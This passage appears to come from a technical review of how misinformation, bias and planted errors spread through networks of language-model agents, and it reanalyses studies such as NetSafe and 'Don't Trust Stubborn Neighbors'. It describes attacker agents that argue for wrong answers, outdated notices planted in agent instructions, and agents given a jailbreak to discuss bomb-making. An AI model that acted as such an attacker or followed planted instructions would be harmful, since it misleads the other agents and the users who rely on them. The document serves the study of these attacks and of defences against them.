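The last three columns are the published values. The links and positions can be deduced from them because each value fits only some graphs. For example, an attacker in the middle of the chain would have a centrality of 0.521, not the published 0.232.

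The "star" is the wheel identified earlier from its efficiency. The other two values also fit a wheel with the attacker at the hub, whereas at the hub of a plain star the attacker would have a centrality of 0.707 and a path vulnerability of 0.833. The identification is based on arithmetic, but it would also explain why the text groups the "star" with the complete network as more connected than the ring, since a plain star has fewer links than a ring of the same size.

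The distinction matters when comparing studies. *Topology Matters* (2025), which measures memory leakage rather than misinformation, tests both graphs and calls them "star-pure" and "star-ring". *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) examines which structure is more vulnerable, a question for which it cites *NetSafe*, but the leaves of its star are linked only to the centre, so its "star" results and those of Yu and colleagues are for different graphs.

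### Recalculating the rank correlations

To compare a measure with the results, Yu and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Five networks form ten pairs. A pair is concordant if the measure and the accuracy put its two networks in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. If C pairs are concordant and D are discordant,

τ = (C − D)/10.

A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant. The ring and the complete network have the same centrality, so one of the ten pairs of graphs is tied, and τ for centrality can only range from −0.9 to 0.9.

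The chain has the lowest centrality and the highest accuracy on facts, the "star" has the highest centrality and the lowest accuracy, and the tree ranks next to the "star" on both. All nine untied pairs of graphs are discordant, so τ between centrality and accuracy is −0.90. We would expect a negative τ if a more central attacker does more damage, but the researchers read it as a failure of the measure.

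For path vulnerability, they reported +0.70 on the same questions. But this measure also falls as accuracy rises, with one concordant pair and eight discordant, so its correlation with accuracy is −0.70. They appear to have reversed the sign for their own measure but not for the other two. In the first version, they concluded that only path vulnerability was somewhat correlated with the results, and the abstract presented the new static measures as better than traditional ones.

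In the table below, a positive value for any measure means that it correctly predicts lower accuracy. The values were recalculated from the published accuracies and appear in neither version of the paper. The table also adds two simple measures for comparison, the attacker's degree and its mean distance to the honest agents, where a shorter distance predicts more damage.

| Measure | Facts | Commonsense | Mathematics | Mean | Printed mean |
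|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's centrality | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Path vulnerability | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Attacker's mean distance | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.23 | – |
| Attacker's degree | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.13 | – |
| Network efficiency | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

The printed table has a second error, which gives path vulnerability a correlation of 0.10 on commonsense questions. The published accuracies yield 0.50, with seven pairs in favour and two against. The error lowers the printed mean to 0.37.

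Eigenvector centrality, a standard network-science measure, therefore did slightly better than path vulnerability, which was meant to replace it, but the margin is too small to matter. If the agents had actually communicated over a plain star, path vulnerability would also average 0.57.

The negative values on mathematics are partly an artefact of using final accuracy. Without an attacker, the wheel and the complete network scored 89.4% on mathematics and the chain and tree 87.6%, so the efficient networks were already better at these problems. Ranking the networks by points lost removes this advantage. Centrality then scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20 on the three question sets (a mean of 0.60), while path vulnerability averages 0.47 and efficiency 0.23. Centrality still has the highest mean, but the losses on mathematics differ by only 1.4 points, so the mathematics results are weak evidence under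 either ranking.

### How little five graphs can prove

With only five networks, a correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two of the 120 possible rankings agree with centrality on all nine untied pairs, so a measure unrelated to the damage would do this well about one time in 60. For path vulnerability's result on facts, the chance is one in 15. The 0.90 correlations on facts and commonsense aren't two independent successes, since the graphs, the attacker's positions and the model were the same. The order of accuracy on mathematics is probably noise, yet efficiency matched it on nine of ten pairs, in the direction opposite to the one predicted, which happens by chance one time in 24.

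The larger problem is that the attacker's position changed along with the structure, so the results can't show whether chains limit misinformation or attackers at the edge spread less of it. The results also can't show that centrality predicts spread better than a structure's label does, because each label appears only once and so fits its own result perfectly.

In the ACL version, Yu and colleagues did move the attacker within three of the networks, using the commonsense questions:

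| Move | Attacker's centrality | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, from the end to the second agent | 0.232 to 0.418 | 65.4 to 67.5 |
| Tree, from the root to its left child | 0.512 to 0.602 | 57.5 to 58.0 |
| Wheel, from the hub to the rim | 0.544 to 0.375 | 53.5 to 55.5 |

The centralities after each move are again calculated from the graphs, assuming that the tree's left child is the one with two leaves. Damage changed in the direction centrality predicts only in the wheel. In the chain and the tree, the more central attacker did slightly less damage. The changes are small enough to be noise, and the accuracy of the chain with the moved attacker swung by up to five points from one turn to the next. Still, nearly doubling the attacker's centrality in the chain didn't lower accuracy at all, while the chain and the wheel differed in accuracy by 12 points. Centrality may therefore have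 ranked the five networks well because it happened to track some other difference between them, such as how many honest neighbours each agent had.

### More graphs, more agents and other models

The ACL version moved the static measures to an appendix. It kept the table of correlations unchanged, but its abstract no longer claims that the new measures did better. The revision also removed a contradiction between the first version's abstract, which said networks were safer when the attacker was further away on average, and its discussion, which said they were safer when the attacker was closer. The recalculated correlations for mean distance support the first abstract on facts and commonsense.

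The researchers also tested three other networks on facts. A "two-centre star" of six agents scored 81.2%, 14 points more than the original "star", so knowing that a network is some sort of star would have been little help in predicting its accuracy. A layered network of six scored 85.2% and a grid of nine 85.6%, both slightly above the chain. The grid has 12 links, or an average of 2.7 neighbours per agent compared with 1.7 in the chain, so again more links didn't mean more damage. But the grid also had eight honest agents to one attacker. These three networks would have been a natural test of whether centrality can rank graphs it wasn't chosen on, but the researchers don't give attacker positions or static measures for them.

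They also report that larger systems are more vulnerable. Their main example is the "star", whose accuracy on facts supposedly fell from 75.03% to 74.88% and then 71.1% as they added honest agents. However, 75.03% is the tree's result in the main table, and the "star" with five honest agents scored 66.8%. Elsewhere they describe 74.88% as the peak for the "star", which is only possible if it started from the lower figure. Increasing the honest agents from five to seven therefore raised accuracy by eight points, and increasing them to nine lost about half of that gain. The tree also did better with more honest agents, at 83.9% and 82.6%. The figures thus suggest that adding honest agents helped, up to a point.

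The measure that best predicted the results for GPT-4o-mini was not the best for Claude 3 Haiku, even on the same five graphs. All five Haiku networks started with 76% to 79% accuracy on facts and ended far below the 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false questions, so most honest agents had adopted the attacker's answer. The chain again did best and the star worst, but the tree (20.0%) and the complete network (18.9%) now both beat the ring (15.1%). Scored as before, efficiency has a correlation of 0.60, centrality 0.50 and path vulnerability 0.30.

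With Haiku, the network seems to have affected the speed of the spread more than its final reach. After one exchange of messages, accuracy had fallen by 1.5 to 3.7 points in the chain, ring and tree, where the attacker had one or two neighbours, and by 13 to 17 points in the complete network and the wheel, where it had five. On the fourth turn, accuracy was still 61% in the chain but only 28% in the wheel. An argument that starts at one end of a six-agent chain can't reach the other end before the sixth turn, so the chain would have looked much safer than it turned out to be if the experiment had stopped on the fourth.

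In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that network structure affected how fast false claims spread. They tested ten models on three network structures, and up to 96% of honest agents accepted the fabricated claims. The agents could also search a shared collection of web pages. Agents promoting a claim added supporting articles to this collection, as did any honest agent that accepted the claim. A claim could therefore reach an agent without passing along a network link, and a measure of the message graph would not capture that route.

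### Why bias and harmful content hardly spread

Yu and colleagues ran the same five networks on 103 stereotypes, such as the statement that all men are terrible communicators. The agents had to judge whether each statement was correct, and the attacker argued that it was. With GPT-4o-mini, the honest agents ended with an accuracy of at least 99.8% in every network. They influenced the attacker instead, whose accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete network but never exceeded 10.9% in the tree. Even with two attackers, the honest agents' accuracy stayed above 95%.

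In the test of harmful content, the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo and gave five of the six agents in a complete network a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. These attackers then discussed requests such as how to build a bomb. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automated moderation tool gave the attackers' messages an average toxicity score of 0.920 and the honest agent's messages 0.097.

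The researchers attribute this to safety training, which has taught each model to recognise prejudice and dangerous requests, so an honest agent rejects them no matter how many neighbours repeat them. A plausible false statement is harder to recognise. This explanation fits the low toxicity score, since the honest agent had five attackers as neighbours and no honest ones. On this account, the response function for prejudice or dangerous requests stays near zero for any number of contacts, so no graph measure can predict differences in their spread.

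The harmful-content test is weaker than it looks. The honest agent's task was only to engage in a discussion, and in the published transcript it mostly talks about the value of collaboration and even asks what the user's question is. A toxicity score also measures a message's wording, so it could miss an agent that endorses a dangerous plan in polite language. And because there was only one honest agent, the test could not measure spread through a network, which requires content to pass from one honest agent to another.

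The direction of the argument could also explain the bias results. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for correct statements of fact, so the attacker always had to turn "true" into "false", which it could do by pointing out an omission, as in the thermodynamics example. With stereotypes the attacker had to turn "false" into "true", and it is much harder to defend a claim about all men than to find fault with a sound but incomplete sentence. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found a similar asymmetry on their opinion question, where agents moved from yes to no far more readily than from no to yes. Testing an attacker that defends false statements of fact as true would separate the two explanations, but Yu and colleagues didn't do this.

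Their results for another model, Llama 3.1 70B, probably don't contradict the claim that bias doesn't spread. The honest agents' accuracy on stereotypes did fall, from about 96% to 69% in the chain, 73% in the tree and 70% in the complete network. But most of this loss, 18 to 20 points in each network, came after a single exchange of messages. At that stage, the attacker's message had reached one honest agent in the chain, two in the tree and all five in the complete network. If the attacker had caused the drop, it should have been much larger in the complete network than in the chain. More likely, Llama changes some of its answers whenever it has to reconsider them, which a run without an attacker could have confirmed.

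## An attacker at the hub, at the edge or in a complete network

Yu and colleagues mostly changed the network and the attacker's position together, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, posted in March 2026, compares an attacker at the centre of a star with one at the edge of the same star. It also predicts the outcomes using a social-science model of people's opinions.

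### Two models of opinion averaging

In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, it replaces this opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights sum to 1. If messages can travel from every agent to every other, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, all the opinions converge on a single value. This value is the mean of the starting opinions, weighted by each agent's eigenvector centrality, which is calculated from the matrix of trust weights instead of the matrix of links.

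Suppose each agent in a star of six gives equal weight to itself and to each neighbour. An agent's centrality is then proportional to its degree plus one, which is 6 for the hub and 2 for each leaf, or 16 across all six agents. If one agent starts at 1 and the others at 0, the group will agree on 6/16, or 0.375, when that agent is the hub, and on 2/16, or 0.125, when it is a leaf. In a complete network of six, the group will agree on 1/6, or about 0.167.

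These figures assume that the agent starting at 1 also listens to the others. If it never updates, every other agent ends at 1 in all three cases, and its position affects only how long this takes.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 adds a pull back towards each agent's first opinion, sᵢ. In its simplest form, an agent gives a share ψ of its weight to its neighbours and the rest to its first opinion:

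xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − ψ)sᵢ + ψ × (average of the neighbours' opinions at time t)

The version in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* also lets an agent keep some weight on its current opinion, but the resting point has the same form once ψ is adjusted for this. The agents may still disagree at the end, and a stubborn attacker can no longer pull the honest agents' opinions all the way to 1.

Take six agents with ψ = 0.5. The five honest agents start at 0 and the attacker stays at 1.

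- **Attacker at the hub of a star.** Each leaf reads only the attacker, so it settles at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.
- **Complete network.** Each honest agent reads the attacker and four honest agents. If they settle at x, then x = 0.5 × (1 + 4x)/5, which gives x = 0.17.
- **Attacker on a leaf.** The honest hub settles at h and the four honest leaves at y, where y = 0.5h and h = 0.5 × (1 + 4y)/5. This gives h = 0.125 and y = 0.0625, so the honest agents' mean is 0.075.

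The order of the three means is the same for any ψ between 0 and 1, but the gaps between them change. At ψ = 0.9, the means are 0.90 for the hub, 0.64 for the complete network and 0.47 for the edge, so position matters less when agents readily give up their first opinions. It matters more in larger groups. With 100 agents and ψ = 0.5, the means are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.003, in the same order.

The example also assumes that honest agents divide their attention equally, but a persuasive attacker may get more than a fifth of it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* gives formulas for how much attention an attacker needs for its opinion to make up over half of the group's final average, with the attacker included in that average. With six agents and ψ = 0.5, an attacker in a complete network needs two thirds of every honest agent's attention. An attacker on a leaf would fall short even with all of the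 hub's attention. An attacker at the hub succeeds without competing for attention, because the leaves read nobody else.

### Attack success in six model families

The researchers tested these predictions with groups of six agents that exchanged messages for ten rounds. They used 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 questions from ToolBench, which they adapted so that agents had to read a request and pick the right software tool from five names. As in *NetSafe*, the agents exchanged answers and reasons, and the attacker defended a wrong answer as its own view. Each agent also reported a probability for each option.

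They scored attacks only on questions that all the honest agents got right by the last round when there was no attacker. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer on these questions and ended with a wrong one. It averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in the complete network and 0.24 with the attacker on a leaf. Averaging the published results for each model gives the following rates:

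| Model | Hub | Complete network | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The predicted order holds for all six models, which is much better evidence than a ranking from one model. But it holds only within a model, since an attacker on a leaf did better against Ministral than an attacker at the hub did against MiniMax.

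The sizes of the success rates can't be compared with the figures in the worked example, because the rates count changed answers and the example gives an average degree of belief. Honest agents that all settled at 0.17 would still give the right answer. Real agents sometimes moved much further. In one ToolBench discussion, Gemini agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and the right one was called "SMS_v2". An attacker on a leaf argued that this obvious name was a trap and that the real tool was "petFood". The hub switched after one exchange, the four honest leaves switched in the next round, and all five still gave the wrong answer in round ten.

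### Agreeable agents and the fit of the model

The researchers also varied the honest agents' traits through their prompts. They told highly agreeable agents to shift their belief by 70–80% whenever a peer gave any reasoning, and moderately agreeable agents to shift by 30–40%, and only if the peer had exposed a real gap. (The published results table calls this trait stubbornness, but the overall pattern makes sense only if its levels refer to agreeableness.) High agreeableness raised a hub attacker's average success from 0.51 to 0.80 and a leaf attacker's from 0.17 to 0.31. Making the honest agents moderately persuasive instead of unpersuasive lowered attack success from 0.44 to 0.37 across all three settings.

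For two of the models, however, the effect of agreeableness depended on the network. With GPT-5 mini, high agreeableness raised a hub attacker's success from 0.47 to 0.83 but lowered an attacker's success in the complete network from 0.155 to 0.025. The effect also reversed with GPT-OSS. The Friedkin-Johnsen model cannot produce this reversal, because a larger ψ always helps the attacker. The prompts may explain it, since they told highly agreeable agents to shift even further when several peers agreed. In a complete network those peers are the honest majority, while a leaf whose only neighbour is the attacker has no such majority to follow.

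The model nevertheless fits individual discussions closely. Depending on the language model and the dataset, it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that agents reported over ten rounds. When the researchers fitted it to only the first seven rounds, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variance in the last three.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so the last three rounds are easy to predict from the seventh. The trait prompts told agents roughly how far to move towards their peers, which already resembles averaging. The weights can also change from question to question. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found large differences in these weights between questions among five agents in a complete network, where confident agents tended to gain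 the most influence.

The defence the researchers tried changed the weights. The system's owner tested agents on questions with known answers, attached a trust score to each agent's messages and told the other agents to favour messages with high scores. With GPT-5 mini, this cut attack success from 0.19 to 0.02. Attack success rose to 0.83 when the attacker answered honestly during the test and lied afterwards, and further tests at random moments lowered it to 0.35. The links stayed the same throughout, so a graph measure that ignores weights would not have reflected any of these changes.

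### One label for the best and the worst case

The highest and lowest attack success in the study both occurred in networks labelled "star". The table compares the three settings on several graph measures, calculated for plain six-agent networks.

| | Hub of star | Complete network | Leaf of star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Honest agents' mean in the worked example | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.075 |
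| Density of the network | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Spectral radius of the network | 2.24 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Attacker's degree | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attacker's betweenness | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's eigenvector centrality | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Attacker's average share of an honest agent's neighbours | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Density and spectral radius fail in the same way as the label because any measure of the whole network has the same value for the star wherever the attacker sits. The attacker's degree distinguishes the hub from a leaf, but it is the same at the hub and in the complete network, where attack success was half as high. These two cases differ in how many other honest agents each honest agent can hear, and the last row of the table reflects this difference. The "star" in *NetSafe* is really a wheel, where each honest agent on the rim also hears its neighbours there, so by the same calculation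 a hub attacker would bring the honest agents only to 0.25.

Eigenvector centrality also ranks the three settings correctly, as it did for Yu and colleagues' five networks on factual questions. But with only three settings, an unrelated measure would have a one in six chance of ranking them correctly.

The researchers conclude that stars have a lower safety margin than complete networks, which is true if the attacker controls the hub. If each of the six agents is equally likely to be the attacker, the star's expected attack success is (0.65 + 5 × 0.24)/6, or 0.31, against 0.33 for the complete network. In that case, protecting the hub matters much more than choosing between the two structures.

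### Agreement in the wrong place

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, EPFL, ICASSP 2026) seems to contradict the idea that agents average opinions at all. The researchers tested DeGroot's model on opinions rather than false claims. Twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discussed a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. A prompt gave each agent a starting opinion (for, neutral or against) and told it to give its own view a weight of 60% or 80%, with the rest divided equally among its neighbours. Another language model scored the agents' messages, and the researchers rescaled the scores to range from 0 to 1.

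The agents usually reached consensus. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across all topics it ended at 0.083, or at 0.165 in runs where the prompts did not state the weights. But DeGroot's model could not predict which opinion they would settle on. Its forecasts had a root mean squared error of 0.32 and picked the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

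This was a weak test of centrality because the starting opinions were an even random mix. The weighted mean of 20 such opinions is nearly always close to the midpoint, whichever agents are central, so the large error mainly shows that the groups moved away from the midpoint together.

Yazici and colleagues ran a better test on two topics, using groups in which most agents started on the same side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that began mostly in favour could also end up against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval. The final opinion thus depended heavily on the topic and much less on the agents' initial opinions, which suggests a model prior, an answer that the model tends to give before any exchange with other agents.

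The network did predict how quickly agents came to agree. In DeGroot's model, disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the trust-weight matrix with the second-largest absolute value. The halving time is 3.1 rounds for λ₂ = 0.8 and 6.6 for λ₂ = 0.9. The measured times followed the formula closely. Some of the variation in λ₂ came from the weights stated in the prompts rather than from the links, but denser random networks also reached agreement faster.

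### What could reconcile the two results

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the honest agents' first opinions were the answers they gave before reading any messages, so a pull towards the first opinion was also a pull towards the model prior. In the EPFL study, a prompt assigned the first opinions, so they could differ from the prior, and the agents drifted towards the prior.

A small change to the Friedkin-Johnsen model would therefore account for both results. If p is the model prior, replace the first opinion with p:

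xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − ψ)p + ψ × (average of the neighbours' opinions at time t)

If ψ is below 1 and every agent updates, they all settle at p, regardless of the network or their starting opinions. If one agent is committed to 1 and the others have a prior of 0, the resting points are the 0.50, 0.17 and 0.075 from the worked example. On this account, the attacker's position matters because the attacker isn't drawn toward p as the other agents are.

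*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this change. The researchers had 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted models with and without a pull on every agent towards the same fixed opinion. Including this pull cut the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. The weight on agents' assigned starting opinions never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of them. The researchers acknowledge that the shared pull may partly reflect the prompts or the method of scoring opinions.

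Their fitted weights also suggest how much an attacker's position in the network would matter. On gun control, neighbours received 49% of the weight with Gemma 3 but 1% with Llama 3.1, excluding the weight on an agent's current opinion, which affects only the speed of change. These shares are values of ψ in the modified model, so a hub attacker would move the Gemma agents about halfway to its own opinion and the Llama agents hardly at all. This is an extrapolation, since none of these discussions had an attacker.

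The prior depends partly on whether the question has a factual answer. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, studied conversations between two agents. The agents tended towards a firm statement of the consensus on scientific matters such as vaccination, and towards a more neutral position on matters of taste. A prior towards the scientific consensus works against an attacker who promotes a falsehood. The questions in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* favoured the honest agents in this way, because the researchers kept only questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker.

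A group can come to believe a falsehood without an attacker when the prior is wrong. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested eight small open models in groups of 12, arranged as a star, a ring, a complete network or a small-world network (a mostly local network with a few shortcuts). The arrangement changed the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the choice of model changed it by up to 0.82. In larger simulations based on the models' measured responses, four of the eight models usually ended up believing the false claims.

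The title of that paper is stronger than its evidence supports, at least for attackers. The groups of 12 had no committed agent, and in that case the modified model also predicts that the network will not affect the final opinion. Dhayalkar did add committed agents who supported the truth to the simulations, but even when they made up 10% of the population, they moved the mean belief by no more than 0.15. Commitment alone may therefore not be enough to change a group's opinion much. These agents could only state a percentage in fixed wording, while the attacker in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* wrote arguments and answered objections.

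The averaging is also only an approximation. Dhayalkar measured exchanges between agents with clearly different opinions, and in 5% to 24% of them the agent moved away from its peer's position, which no weighted average can reproduce.

The length of the discussion may explain some of the remaining difference. If agents average as in DeGroot's model but also move 5% of the way towards the prior in each round, the starting opinions keep 60% of their influence after the ten rounds of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, but only 2% after the 80 rounds of the EPFL study.

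## Spectral radius and the message budget

The spectral radius comes from models of simple contagion, which two papers from 2026 apply to language-model agents. In these models, an extra neighbour does not reduce the influence of the others. They differ in this from the averaging models in the last section, where each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among its neighbours.

### When a false claim takes hold

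In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (July 2026), Niu, Shu and Zhao track a single false claim. At any moment, each agent is in one of four states: it has not encountered the claim, has received it without repeating it, is repeating it as true, or has explicitly rejected it. An agent that has rejected the claim becomes vulnerable again if it loses the correction.

The condition for the claim to spread follows in four steps:

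1. While an agent is repeating the claim, it exposes each neighbour to it *c* times on average.
2. Each exposure leads the neighbour to adopt the claim with probability *q*.
3. As long as few agents hold the claim, each holder therefore produces about *qc* new holders per link.
4. From one generation of holders to the next, their number soon settles into growing by a factor of R = *q* × *c* × λ, where λ is the spectral radius. If this reproduction factor is above 1, the claim takes hold. If it is below 1, the claim dies out.

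A star of six agents shows why the last step uses the spectral radius rather than the average number of links. A hub that holds the claim passes it to 5*qc* leaves on average, and each leaf passes it back to the hub *qc* times on average. Over two generations, the number of holders grows by a factor of 5(*qc*)², which is √5 × *qc* per generation, where √5 (about 2.24) is the star's spectral radius.

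This calculation counts the hub twice, so it makes sense only if the hub has since dropped the claim and can adopt it again. Such double counting matters less in a large network, where the claim has many new agents to reach, than in a group of six, where it runs out of new agents almost immediately.

In the formula, checking facts in advance and rejecting a claim on receipt both lower *q*, while correcting an agent that already repeats the claim lowers *c*.

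### A fixed message budget

The formula assumes that *c* stays the same as the network gains links, which is reasonable if an agent's message goes to all its neighbours. Suppose instead that an agent can send only *b* messages while it holds the claim and divides them equally among its *d* neighbours. Each neighbour receives *b*/*d* messages, so the agent produces *d* × *q* × *b*/*d* = *qb* new holders. This number does not depend on *d*, so R = *qb* in any network in which every agent sends to at least one other and all agents are equally susceptible.

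The spectral radius is also the same for every network if readers have the fixed budget, because the weights on each agent's incoming links then add up to the same total. The averaging models have this property, which helps explain why the complete network wasn't the most dangerous in them. A fixed budget for readers is probably more realistic for language models, because an agent can send the same text to five others without extra work, but an agent that reads five messages has to weigh them against one another.

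### Enough links to check an answer

Niu, Shu and Zhao also require agents to have enough neighbours to check their answers, because if links only helped false claims, the safest network would have none. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and those of its neighbours, and all answers are independent and equally likely to be right.

In one example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and the target is 90%. A majority vote among 15 agents is right 88.7% of the time. A 16th vote adds nothing because it only creates ties, and a 17th raises the figure to 90.1%. Counting its own vote, each agent therefore needs at least 16 neighbours.

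The two requirements can conflict because a network's spectral radius is at least its mean degree, which is at least its lowest degree. If every agent needs at least *k* links, R must be at least *qck*. A network in which every agent has exactly *k* links reaches this minimum. Adding a hub would raise the spectral radius without helping the agents with the fewest links.

With *c* = 0.12, the outcome depends on how readily agents adopt the claim. The table assumes that all agents have the same number of links.

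| Adoption probability | R with 16 links each | Most links each with R below 1 | Numbers of links that meet both demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (all possible) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | None |

In the last case, no network meets both demands. The middle row formalizes Shen and colleagues' finding that accuracy was highest at an intermediate density. Under a fixed sender budget, this upper limit on links disappears because adding links improves the vote without raising R.

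The weakest assumption is that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that run the same model often share its misconceptions. If all 32 agents give the same wrong answer on 15% of questions, adding links cannot raise accuracy above 85%, so a 90% target is impossible even when false claims hardly spread.

### Simulations and the grok-4.3 experiment

Niu, Shu and Zhao ran 21,000 simulations of their model on networks of 32 agents with 8 to 30 links each. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated the claim at some point. With a fixed exposure per link and an adoption probability of 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links each (R = 0.64) and 19.6% with 30 links (R = 1.20). With an adoption probability of 2/3, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%. Large outbreaks are more likely when R is above 1, but not certain.

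Under a fixed sender budget, the condition for early growth does not depend on the network, but the network can still affect how far a claim eventually spreads. With R = 1.2, the outbreak rate ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the number of links.

The researchers then tested six instances of grok-4.3, a model from xAI, on 36 two-choice questions about fictional situations. The three networks they used were a ring, a network with four links per agent, and a complete network, and each denser network contained all the links of the sparser ones. In each trial, they planted a false answer with one agent. They asked each of the other agents for its answer once, when the false answer first reached it, and only agents that adopted the false answer passed it on.

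| | Ring | Four links each | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate neighbours who adopted the claim | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Share of exposed neighbours who adopted it | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of the other five agents who ever adopted it | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The first two rows cover all 36 questions. The last covers the 12 on which the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped.

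These results are almost no evidence of how gullible grok-4.3 is. The prompt gave each agent a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and gave the neighbour's false report a reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the stated reliabilities. It adopted the false report when its own source was less reliable (0.74 or 0.78), said it was unsure when the two were equal, and kept its own answer when its source was more reliable.

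Two of the six agents were therefore certain to adopt the claim once it reached them, and the other four never would. If those two are neighbors on the ring, every figure in the table follows from the rule without running a model. In the complete network, for example, the claim reaches two susceptible agents when it starts with one of the four resistant agents, and one when it starts with a susceptible agent, so the average is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1)/6 = 1.67. In the ring, resistant agents sometimes prevent the claim from reaching the susceptible ones.

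The experiment confirms the model's mechanism, in which more links expose more neighbours and each exposure remains as effective as before. But the researchers built the constant adoption rate into the task, and the main open question is whether it holds for real arguments.

Neither the simulations nor the experiment can show that the spectral radius predicts better than a simple count of links. In every network tested, all agents had the same degree, and the spectral radius of such a network equals that degree. Comparing a chain of six agents with a star of six would be a better test, because the two have the same number of links but different spectral radii.

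### Error cascades in six agent frameworks

*From Spark to Fire*, posted in March 2026, uses a similar model with existing agent software. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds an error, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here δ is the probability that an agent drops the error in a round, and β is the probability that a neighbour holding the error passes it on. The product is the probability that none of the agents that i reads passes the error on. While few agents hold the error, their number grows if βλ > δ. This is the earlier condition with β/δ in place of *qc*, since an agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average.

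The researchers tested six frameworks with three or four agents each. LangChain and MetaGPT are chains, LangGraph and CrewAI are stars, and in AutoGen and CAMEL all agents read a shared conversation. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that relied on it. The error reached every agent in five of the frameworks and 89% of agents in LangChain. It moved along the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, the share jumped once the hub adopted the error, because the hub passed it to all the workers. In LangGraph, the share was already high by the second message.

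An error planted at a star's hub infected 100% of agents, compared with 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with a worker. In the linear model, a seed's early effect is proportional to its eigenvector centrality, which is only 1.73 times as high for the hub of a four-agent star as for a worker. Centrality identifies the more dangerous position but greatly underestimates the difference. A supervisor may review what workers send it while workers just follow its instructions, in which case the two directions of a link need different values of β. The worker results are also below 25%, the share that one seeded agent in four represents, so either the seeded workers often failed to repeat the error or the figures exclude them. This may account for some of the gap.

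A separate calibration test shows that a value of β transfers poorly from one network to another. Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, and the researchers counted how many agents repeated a meaningless codeword.

| Network of five | Spectral radius | Fitted β | β × spectral radius | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
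| Complete network | 4 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

β was much lower in the complete network than in the star, so βλ hardly changed even though the spectral radius λ doubled. If β depended only on the agents, it would be about the same in every row. A fixed attention budget would produce roughly this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the fitted model gave every agent the same starting probability, and β may include the effect of the seed's position. In the one-way chain, the condition βλ > δ predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached nearly everyone.

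The condition is also too easy to satisfy. The fitted δ was at most 0.025 in these networks, so almost any network with a two-way link would exceed the threshold. When the researchers added software that checked claims before passing messages on, without changing the links, final coverage in LangGraph fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but βλ was still greater than δ. The researchers call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

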